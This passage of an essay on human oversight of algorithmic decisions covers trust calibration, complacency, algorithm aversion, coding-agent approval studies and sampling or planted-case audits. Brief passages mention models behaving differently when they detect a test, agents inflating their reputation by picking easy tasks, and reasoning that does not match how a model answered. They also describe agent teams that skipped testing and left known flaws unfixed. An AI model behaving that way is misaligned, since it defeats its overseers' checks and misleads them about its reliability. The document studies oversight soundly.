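This is a good reason to measure monitoring, but a weaker reason to treat a lack of monitoring as trust. On that definition, a manager who stops reading claims because she has no time would count as trusting, even if she expects half of them to be wrong. If trust instead means being willing to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act well, people can have that attitude towards software, though they may be mistaken about what the software is like.

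A manager overseeing a fixed expense program needs to know only whether it is reliable. Tomašev and colleagues likewise describe well-calibrated trust as trust that matches a system's actual capabilities. Evaluation awareness makes this standard less adequate for recent language models, because a model that can do a task properly may still do it differently when it detects a test. The manager then has to ask something close to what she would ask about an employee's integrity, whether or not the model has any principles.

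A manager can also trust a person in situations that nobody foresaw. If every hotel within the limit is full, she expects a trusted employee to do something sensible and tell her about it. She doesn't know what her software will do in the same situation if she has only tested it on ordinary bookings.

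## Do people who trust an algorithm stop checking it?

Firms usually rely on a reviewer to notice errors once software is in use, however well they have tested it. Researchers who studied autopilots, ships and factories doubted this arrangement long before firms used algorithms to rank job applicants. People who work with a reliable machine tend to check it less, and they miss many of its rare errors. But people also reject good advice from machines, and participants often did so even in a well-known experiment on too much trust.

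### Trust that matches the machine

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004) begin *Trust in automation* with cases like these and argue for calibration, a match between people's trust in a machine and its abilities, which Tomašev and colleagues also describe. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

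A reviewer can have the right amount of trust in software overall but trust it too much on some tasks and too little on others. Suppose expense software handles 99.9% of taxi receipts correctly but only 90% of foreign hotel bills. If she trusts it equally on both, she will probably check too many receipts and too few hotel bills. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity. They use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or larger differences in reliability than to small ones, so a reviewer could easily overlook an update that made the software slightly worse.

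Like Mayer and colleagues, Lee and See separate trust from the behaviour it leads to, and they stress that trust only partly determines how much people rely on a machine. A reviewer may trust the software completely and still read every claim because her boss told her to.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring that falls below some appropriate rate and leads to failures. The rule for a single check, that it should save more on average than it costs, gives one such rate. If the software makes an error in one case in 200, and a £3 check catches four errors in five, checking a £480 hotel bill saves only £1.92 on average, so it is sensible to skip it. Checking a £5,000 invoice saves £20 on average, so a reviewer who skips it is complacent.

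### Why rare errors get past reviewers

A reviewer who sees 40 cases a day from this software will encounter one error a week on average, and none in 37% of weeks. At three minutes a case, she spends ten hours a week checking.

False alarms make her job harder. If she catches 80% of errors but also wrongly suspects 2% of correct cases, then in an average week she raises about four false alarms and catches 0.8 real errors. About one in six of her suspicions is right, so she may reasonably start to doubt herself.

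A reviewer who checks less carefully sees fewer errors, which makes the software look better than it is. Suppose she reviews 200 cases a week and the software is wrong in one of them. If she starts to skim and catches only 20% of errors, she finds one every five weeks, and the software seems to be wrong once in 1,000 cases. Her trust rises because of her own inattention, which gives her a reason to skim even more. She won't discover that she has underestimated the error rate unless somebody else finds the errors she missed and tells her.

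Attention also fades over time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review about pilots, cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours and became worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watched. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Most office reviewers are in this situation, since they have other work and can always look at the software's decisions later.

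*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more failures when a machine failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. So people may pay less attention simply because a machine is doing the work, even when it makes many errors. Both experts and novices show complacency.

### Do recruiters fall asleep at the wheel?

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether better AI makes recruiters less careful, as the model by Athey and colleagues predicts. Its author, Dell'Acqua, hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website, and each assessed 44 applicants for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so there was a right answer for every applicant. Recruiters received their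 usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters first assessed four applicants without AI and then eight with any AI they had been given, learning after each decision whether they had been right. Only the 32 decisions after these counted. The main results leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

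The table combines the averages for recruiters without AI with the estimated effects of each AI.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They were also slightly less accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for lower accuracy is stronger on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, but is still only borderline significant.

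Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, although Dell'Acqua concludes that those with the better AI became inattentive. Recruiters with the weaker AI took much longer, perhaps because an adviser that is often wrong gives people one more thing to think about. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application, the other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

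A bigger problem, as Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that recruiters with the 85% AI overrode it often enough to bring their accuracy down to 74%. They could have been right 85% of the time by accepting everything it recommended. The recruiters with the 75% AI did no better than their AI alone. On this reading, recruiters lost accuracy mainly because they rejected good advice, and an employer who wanted only accurate predictions should have left the recruiters out. An employer might still want a person involved, for example because applicants can tailor their CVs to software.

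Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so recruiters may have reacted to the wording.

Recruiters followed the AI that was 75% accurate in only about 53% of cases, which is strangely low. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it in about 61% of cases, if its errors and theirs were unrelated. So either these recruiters deliberately disagreed with the AI, or the measure of following it captures something other than agreement.

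Dell'Acqua's theory explains why a better AI could do harm. A recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision. She can accept the AI's advice without effort, or make an effort that reduces that gain by C and be certain of the right answer. If C is 0.1, she makes the effort whenever the AI leaves her less than 90% sure. She therefore does the work and is always right with an AI that leaves her 80% sure, but accepts the advice of one that leaves her 92% sure and is right 92% of the time. In this model, her decisions improve if she underestimates the better AI. If she wrongly thinks she can be only 85% sure, she does the work and gets every decision right.

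Keeping reviewers alert is useful only if they can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that reviewers who make an effort are always right, but recruiters working without AI were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. If an AI is right 92% of the time and a diligent recruiter is right 72% of the time, replacing the AI's judgement with the recruiter's makes decisions worse.

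Experience made recruiters more independent of the AI. Experienced recruiters gained more than inexperienced ones from the AI that was 75% accurate, but less from the perfect AI. The perfect AI's advice raised accuracy by 11 percentage points among experienced recruiters and by 17 among inexperienced ones.

### When people reject a good algorithm

The best-known evidence that people reject good advice comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, reports that participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when those were worse. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

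Reacting strongly to one error is usually a mistake. If careful reviewers have found five errors in 1,000 decisions made by a firm's software, a sixth raises the estimated error rate from 0.5% to about 0.6%. If people make errors in 2% of the same cases, the firm should keep using the software. A single error deserves a stronger reaction if it reveals a fault that will recur, such as misreading every American date.

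Aversion may have affected Dell'Acqua's recruiters too. An AI that is right 85% of the time has a 73% chance of making at least one mistake in eight practice applications, so most of the recruiters who used it had probably seen it fail. The experiment can't show whether this is why they overrode it later.

Complacency and aversion could both result from judging an algorithm by the errors one happens to see. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the algorithm fail, whereas a reviewer who skims sees almost no failures and concludes that there are none. The same person could therefore trust a hiring tool too much for a year, then read about one absurd rejection and start ignoring its recommendations.

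Later studies suggest that several conditions affect whether people avoid an algorithm or rely on it. According to Barot, people don't show aversion in purely deterministic tasks such as logical calculations. Very short deadlines make people follow an algorithm more closely. Aversion also weakens when people have some influence over the result. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts slightly.

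Expertise has less consistent effects. Barot describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received diagnostic advice. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. This may be because they saw the advice before forming their own view, in which case the problem has little to do with trust in algorithms.

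In another study that Barot reviews, Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians to choose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw an algorithm's recommendations did about as well overall as those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the algorithm alone, so the clinicians failed to use much of its good advice. They still followed some of its bad advice, and when the algorithm was wrong, they did worse than clinicians who hadn't seen its recommendation. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning were less likely to follow recommendations, whether those were correct or not.

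How often people agree with an algorithm is a poor measure of how well they supervise it. A reviewer who accepts 95% of recommendations may be rejecting exactly the 5% that are wrong, or a random 5%. To tell the difference, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong.

### What people say they would do

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked how trust relates to checking. They recruited 56 students in Milan, most of them in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven short videos of everyday activities, answered a question about each one, and then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI. Some of these answers were the correct ones from the data set, and others contained errors that the researchers had added.

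After each video, the students rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether, on a similar future task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify its output independently, or delegate the task fully. In the 392 trials, they chose verification 58.7% of the time, rejection 29.1% and full delegation 12.2%. Trust and willingness to delegate had a correlation of 0.52. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high.

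| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use with verification | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Students kept control in 79.3% of the trials in which they rated their trust at 3 or 4. This is compatible with the strong link between trust and delegation, because trust affected both whether students used the AI and whether they wanted to verify it. As trust rose from low to moderately high, students mostly moved from rejecting the AI to using it with verification. It was only at the highest rating that many no longer wanted to verify it. Someone who distrusts an AI may have nothing to check because she doesn't use it, so a little more trust can lead to more checking.

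Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only intentions. The students didn't have to verify anything, and their choices had no effect on the next task. Saying they would verify took no effort and sounded responsible. Verifying could also mean anything from glancing at the video to working out the whole answer again. The study is good evidence that people can trust an AI highly and still think they ought to check it, but weak evidence that they would check it when busy.

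Even within the short session, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each task. The increase remained after the researchers accounted for trust, which showed no such trend. This result was exploratory, and fatigue or familiarity could explain it.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found another gap between trust and reliance. They gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The groups' trust ratings did not differ, but their dependence on the aid followed its reliability. People apparently changed how they used the aid without reporting a change in trust, so a firm that surveys its reviewers about their trust in a hiring tool could miss a change in how they use it.

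### What people do with coding agents

A much larger set of data on behaviour comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies people who use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it do so throughout about 20% of their sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

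Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that they had changed how they supervised it. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, and the interruptions are the best sign in these data that people who approve fewer actions individually are still watching. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. The number of interruptions therefore doesn't measure how many errors people caught. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so their higher rate of automatic approval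 may partly reflect who stayed.

On Anthropic's wider platform, people seemed to supervise complex work less closely than simple work. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, even though complex tasks offer more opportunities for error.

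Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who had to approve actions approved 97% of the requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine request.

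Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests in the same session. Older research on attention would predict this decline.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers with their own files at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with automated checks, so it has an interest in showing that people review badly. Even so, the real detection rate would have to be several times higher before a firm could rely on such approvals. At a 5% detection rate, a £3 check of a £480 bill saves money only if more than one bill in eight is faulty.

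Users were much more critical when the agent showed them a plan for the work, and rejected 39% of plans. A rejected plan may only mean that the user preferred another approach. But a developer can judge a plan against what she wants, whereas a single command may mean little to her. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) makes a similar point about coding agents that ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. Even someone paying full attention can then have no good reason to reject a command.

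Explanations don't necessarily make people check an algorithm more carefully. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Explaining a hiring tool's rejection with "lacks relevant experience" may therefore only make the rejection more persuasive. An explanation that includes the missing qualification gives the reviewer something to look for in the CV.

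### What reviewers gain from checking

Many reviewers would check more if it were in their interest. The firm can easily count the cases a reviewer completes, but it usually struggles to see how carefully she works.

Two reviewers might each handle 800 cases a month, of which the software gets four wrong. One checks carefully, spends 40 hours on the cases and catches 80% of the errors. The other skims, spends ten hours and catches 20%. On average, the careful reviewer misses 0.8 errors a month and the skimmer misses 3.2. The firm may never learn about this difference of fewer than three cases in 800, since a wrongly rejected applicant seldom finds out why. But it will notice the 30 hours the skimmer saves. If it praises the faster reviewer or raises everyone's target to match, it gives reviewers an incentive to stop checking.

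Blame can have the same effect. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability p that the software is wrong. If she accepts its recommendation and it is wrong, she suffers blame a. If she overrides it and it was right, she suffers blame b. Overriding is better for her when

p × a > (1 − p) × b,

which means when p is above b / (a + b). If both mistakes bring equal blame, she overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings five times as much blame, she has to be more than 83% sure. A written justification for each override raises the bar further, unless she also has to justify her approvals.

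Barot notes that when people hold the algorithm responsible for a decision, departing from it can seem risky to the person who does so. One of Barot's examples is the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Bank employees formally decided whether to lend, but according to Barot they never contested the scores. An employee can point to a low score to justify refusing a customer, but she has to explain herself if she lends to him and the bank loses the money.

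If a firm severely punishes reviewers for every error they let through, they may override good recommendations to protect themselves. Paying for accuracy doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus worth about half an hour's pay for an hour's work, but they had little ability to see where the AI was wrong, and those with the 85% AI did worse than if they had accepted all its advice.

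To reward good checking, a firm also has to know who is doing it. A reviewer who skims and one who checks carefully will both approve more than 99% of cases if they rarely raise false alarms, and in many months nobody will discover an error that either of them missed. The firm can reliably tell them apart only by rechecking a sample of their cases or planting cases with known errors.

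## How much of an algorithm's output should be checked, and how?

Suppose a firm uses software to screen 10,000 job applications a month. The software rejects most applicants and passes the rest on to a hiring manager. A reviewer can check one decision for €4, and she catches 80% of the wrong ones. Each wrong decision costs the firm €500 on average, either because it loses a good applicant or because it wastes time interviewing a hopeless one. Under the rule for a single check, reviewing every decision pays when

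q × 0.8 × €500 > €4,

which means when the software's error rate, q, is above 1%.

If q is 3%, the software makes 300 wrong decisions a month. Full review costs €40,000 and catches 240 of them, which saves €120,000. If q is 0.5%, full review still costs €40,000 but saves only €20,000. So the firm has to know roughly what q is before it can decide how much to check. The €500 per wrong decision covers only the firm's own losses. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose far more, and a firm that counted this loss would check at lower error rates too.

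### How many reviews are enough?

The firm can estimate q with little work by reviewing a random sample, much as it could test expense software on old claims. If q were 1% and reviewers caught every error, the chance of finding none in n reviews would be 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So if reviewers find no errors in about 300 reviews, the firm can be 95% confident that q is below 1%.

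If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, each review has a 0.8% chance of detecting one. The chance that n reviews detect no errors is then 0.992^n, which falls below 5% at 373 reviews. These reviews cost about €1,500, and the firm would need almost the same number if it had 100,000 applications.

Good software often fails this test. Software with an error rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing, because the test allows no detected errors in 373 cases. The firm can allow one detected error at the same level of confidence if it reviews 592 cases, or two if it reviews 785. Reviewing 785 cases raises the chance that this software passes from 22% to 39%. The firm should fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps adding reviews until the result looks good, it will approve bad software too often.

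### Which decisions should reviewers see?

These calculations work only if every decision has the same chance of being in the sample. Reviewers who choose their own cases will probably pick applications that look odd, and the error rate among those is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. Checking the first 373 applications of the month would understate the error rate if the software makes more mistakes on applications for a job that the firm advertised on the 20th.

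The sample must also include rejected applicants. Suppose the software passes 1,000 applicants and rejects 9,000, and 2% of the decisions in each group are wrong. Hiring managers will meet the 20 unsuitable applicants at interviews and complain about them. The 180 suitable applicants the software rejected will find jobs elsewhere, and the firm will probably never hear about them. A vendor who receives only the managers' complaints may make the software stricter, which would increase wrongful rejections.

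It is hard to tell whether a rejection was wrong. A reviewer can compare the application with the job requirements, but she can't see how well the applicant would have done the job. The firm could interview a few rejected applicants at random without telling the interviewers which ones they are. Each interview costs much more than €4, but the interviews can reveal whether the requirements themselves exclude good people.

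An algorithm can have a low average error rate but a high one for a particular group. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe hiring software that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 applicants are in this position and the software gets 8% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is just under 0.9%, so full review seems not to be worthwhile. But reviewing only these 500 applications would cost €2,000 and save €16,000. A random sample of 373 would contain about 19 of them, and reviewers would have a 29% chance of detecting no errors among them. To be confident that the error rate for this group is below 1%, the firm needs about 373 reviews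 from the group itself, which it could collect over several months.

### Before the decision or after it?

Approval in advance can stop a wrong decision before it harms anyone, but it delays every decision. An audit afterwards causes no delay, but by then a wrongly rejected applicant may have taken another job. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for actions that are hard to reverse. The screening firm can make its decisions easier to reverse by holding rejection letters for a week. If an audit finds a fault during that week, the firm can screen the whole batch again before anyone receives a letter.

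Too many requests for approval can make reviewers less careful, so *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which designers set checkpoints in advance and other reviews begin when the system behaves unusually or its costs mount up. The screening firm might require approval before the software rejects anyone for a new type of job, and start a review if the rejection rate jumps from 90% to 97% overnight. Such alerts can catch dangers that the firm didn't foresee when it set the checkpoints, but only if the fault makes something look unusual.

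*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists other ways to oversee an AI agent, such as reviewing its plan before it acts, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting it midway. In hiring, reviewing the plan means reading the screening criteria before the software applies them to 10,000 people. Reviewing the criteria could prevent more errors than spending many hours on individual applications. The users of coding agents who approved almost every command were also much more willing to reject a plan.

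### Outcomes or process?

A reviewer can check the outcome, by asking whether the software should have rejected an applicant, or the process, by looking at the transcript, the score and the reasons for it. Process checks can reveal a fault that hasn't yet caused many errors, such as a rule that penalises career breaks when few current applicants have had one. They also help when the firm may never learn whether its decision was right, as with most rejected applicants.

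This is one of five choices about monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues set out. The table applies them to the screening software.

| Choice | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| What to check | The final decisions | The steps that led to them |
| How to follow progress | Infer it from side effects, such as new entries in a database | Get status reports from the software |
| How far to look inside | Only what goes in and what comes out | The software's reasoning, memory and decision logic |
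| How to handle private data | The vendor reveals all the data | The vendor supplies a cryptographic proof that the software ran correctly, without revealing the data |
| Whom to monitor | Only the vendor | The vendor's suppliers too, through signed reports that the vendor passes on |

Tomašev and colleagues consider process checks essential for long or critical tasks, but note that a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. The last row matters if the vendor buys its transcription software from another company. The firm then depends on how well the vendor checks its supplier, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify the vendor's checks.

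### Sending the hard cases to people

A firm that can't afford to review everything can send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) analyses a rule that lets a result stand if some signal, such as a confidence score, reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. The share of cases that end correctly is

c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share that nobody reviews, a is the success rate among those, and h is the success rate among the cases that go to people.

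Two tools with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Suppose that both make 300 errors in 10,000 decisions, and that the firm reviews the 2,000 decisions each tool is least sure about. Reviewers correct 80% of the errors in the cases they check. Tool A tends to be less sure when it is wrong, so its 2,000 cases include 240 of its errors. Reviewers correct 192 of them, which leaves 108 errors overall. Tool B's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so its 2,000 cases include only 60 errors. Reviewers correct 48, which leaves 252. The review costs €8,000 in both cases, but the final decisions are 98.9% correct with Tool A and 97.5% with Tool B.

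To find out which kind of tool it has, the firm needs to review a random sample of the confident cases as well as the uncertain ones. Nothing else in this scheme can catch mistakes in the confident cases.

Software can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, particularly on unfamiliar cases, such as applicants with foreign qualifications it has rarely seen. The firm should therefore send some of these cases to reviewers whatever the score. It should do the same for important appointments. If a mistake over a senior post costs €5,000 instead of €500, a review is worth paying for whenever the error rate is above 0.1%.

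### Checking the reviewers

The sample sizes above depend on reviewers catching 80% of errors. If they catch only 20%, 373 reviews without a detected error show only that q is probably below 4%, and at 4% the software would make 400 wrong decisions a month. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a log of acceptances and rejections doesn't show the catch rate.

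One solution is to plant test cases. Each month, the firm could mix 50 decisions it knows are wrong into a reviewer's work. If she catches 40, her true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted cases should also help her catch more errors, because people tend to miss errors when errors are rare. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands in its coding study.

The planted errors should resemble real ones, and are better drawn from errors found in earlier audits. If the firm makes them by rejecting people with perfect CVs, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and appear better than they are. The firm should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who gets 50 planted errors among 373 real cases will meet an error in about one case in eight and may start to flag correct decisions. It must remove the planted decisions before they affect a real applicant.

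Reviewers may resent being tested. They will probably mind less if the firm tells them that it plants test cases, without saying which ones, and uses the results only for feedback.

An independent second judgement can also catch errors that one reviewer misses. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96%. But the second review adds only 16 percentage points, so reviewing every case twice is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5%. A second review makes more sense for important appointments or for a sample of cases.

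The second reviewer should decide without seeing what the first reviewer or the software decided, because she may otherwise just agree. Each reviewer may also take less care because she expects the other to find the errors. If each then catches only 50% of the errors, together they catch 75%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. Gaube and colleagues found this kind of risk when they wrote out the responsibilities in their hiring example, where two people had formal oversight duties.

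The firm can also use two independent reviewers to estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose each finds 40 errors in the same set of cases, and 32 of those errors are found by both. The second reviewer caught 32 of the first reviewer's 40, or 80%, so her 40 are probably about 80% of the total. That puts the total at about 50. The two reviewers found 48 between them, so they probably missed about two. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

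### Adjusting the checks to the record

After every software update, the firm should go back to heavy checking, starting with a new sample of at least 373 decisions. That is only slightly more than a day's applications, so the firm could hold the decisions until the reviewers have finished. It needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates. It should also keep sampling between updates, because the applicants can change even if the software doesn't.

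Several proposals from 2026 set out more formal rules. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an AI agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. At first, a supervisor reviews all of its output. To be promoted to a higher level, the agent must meet conditions that include a lower correction rate than it had three evaluation periods earlier, and a person must authorise the change. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises too high or the cases become too unfamiliar.

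*The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges that this rule has a weakness, because the correction rate also falls when reviewers stop paying attention. If 500 decisions include ten errors, a careful reviewer might correct eight and one who skims might correct two. The correction rate then drops from 1.6% to 0.4%, and the software may earn more autonomy without having improved. Planted test cases would show that the rate fell because the reviewer was catching fewer errors.

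Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, deals with a different way of misreading the record. The raw success rate is the share of decisions that the software gets right before anyone corrects it. The corrected success rate also includes the errors that reviewers put right. If r is the raw rate and reviewers check everything and catch a share d of errors, the corrected rate is

r + (1 − r) × d.

Suppose the screening software makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 97% of them right. With full review, 99.4% of the final decisions are right. Then an update lowers the software's own accuracy to 90%. Accuracy after review drops only to 98%, so the service still looks good, although the software now makes 1,000 errors a month instead of 300. A manager who attributes the 98% to the software alone might cut back the reviews and let most of those errors through.

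Azevedo uses the term "masking" for the way corrections make software look more accurate than it is. In his main example, the software is right 66.7% of the time and the corrector catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final results are right and the software looks 35% better than it is. He argues that a system's authority should depend on its accuracy before correction. The screening firm can estimate this by saving each of the software's decisions before a reviewer opens it. If reviewers correct 8% of decisions and catch 80% of the errors in planted cases, the software is wrong about 10% of the time (8% divided by 80%).

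Azevedo also derives the smallest share of cases that a firm must review to reach a target success rate p:

(p − r) / ((1 − r) × d).

To get 99% of decisions right with software that is right 97% of the time, the firm must review 83% of them. It can't reach 99.5% even if it reviews everything, and in such a case Azevedo advises against delegating the task until the firm has better software or better reviewers. The formula assumes that reviewers are no more likely to see a wrong decision than a right one. But with a tool like Tool A, whose uncertainty is a good guide to its errors, the firm gets 98.9% of decisions right by reviewing only 20% of them.

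Azevedo's formula for dividing work among tasks seems less useful than the rest of the theory. It delegates the most work where the software is right about 75% of the time, and less than a third as much where it is right 99% of the time. His reason is that reviews seldom find errors in very reliable work. That justifies moving reviewers to other tasks, but it doesn't seem to justify giving reliable software less work.

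Azevedo tested these ideas in simulations and on a reconstructed software-development workflow with 2,400 items. In the simulations, a rule that relied on the corrected rate gave the software 36% too much authority. But the simulator used the same assumptions as the theory, and Azevedo describes the results as internal checks of the model. The simulated reviewers also had a fixed catch rate, so the simulations did not account for boredom.

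*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes shifting authority gradually between an AI and an established method. The organisation acts on a weighted average of their recommendations. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the established method recommends 40%, and the AI has a weight of a quarter, the organisation puts in 45%. A hiring firm can't divide the decision to invite an applicant in this way, but it could average the software's score with a reviewer's.

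The AI's weight falls as a measure of risk rises. The measure is

H × (1 + D) × C,

where H is how uncertain the organisation is about current conditions, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects. The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on its weight, which is sensible for a tool like Tool B.

The paper compares this adaptive rule with five simpler ones in 100 simulations for each of four kinds of AI. The adaptive rule scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that pulled every decision towards the established method did slightly better. The scoring favoured the adaptive rule because it measured the same kind of objective that the rule tries to maximise. On investment performance alone, the adaptive rule's average rank was no better than that of a rule that trusts the AI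 whenever its confidence is high enough. The paper also replays the adaptive rule on past market data, but neither this rule nor Azevedo's has been tested in a working organisation.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving AI agents more authority as their reputation grows, and withdrawing permissions automatically if it suddenly drops. They haven't tested this, and they warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Screening software could also gain an inflated reputation, without anyone intending to deceive, if the firm first uses it to screen applicants for jobs with simple requirements.

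### Who should do the checking?

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three roles, because no single person is well placed to see every kind of problem. In their hiring example, the hiring manager oversees individual cases. A tool flags poor audio and transcripts with many errors, and she can ignore the software's score and assess the applicant herself. A technician watches the overall results, including differences between groups of applicants, and can switch the software off. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness, and can also stop the software.

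All three monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They also have to report to each other. The hiring manager might notice two bad transcripts in a month and not be concerned, while the technician can see that most bad transcripts come from the same group of applicants. The technician may not know that an applicant gave an excellent answer that the software transcribed wrongly.

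Gaube and colleagues stress that, besides an assigned role, reviewers need the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, and the authority and time to act. They tried out their scheme by writing detailed descriptions of oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The descriptions exposed gaps in responsibilities, but they don't show that people in these roles would catch more errors.

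### Software that checks software

A second program could check all 10,000 decisions for much less than €40,000, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that 200 of the software's 300 errors come from bad transcripts, and that the checking program reads the same transcripts. If it misses those 200 errors and catches 80% of the other 100, it finds only 80 of the 300. A checker that works from the recordings could find many more. Tomašev and colleagues warn more generally that too little diversity among AI systems makes them likely to fail together.

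Adding more AI agents can also reduce the amount of checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The agents had one goal for catching cases and another for limiting costs, and they couldn't meet both. In some runs, a single agent did all the work, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model.

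The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. These differences accounted for most of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, which can also arise between two human reviewers.

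Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, and adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Without the specification, the lead was less reliable with two of the models. In a second task, recommending news articles, differences in checking explained less of the gap.

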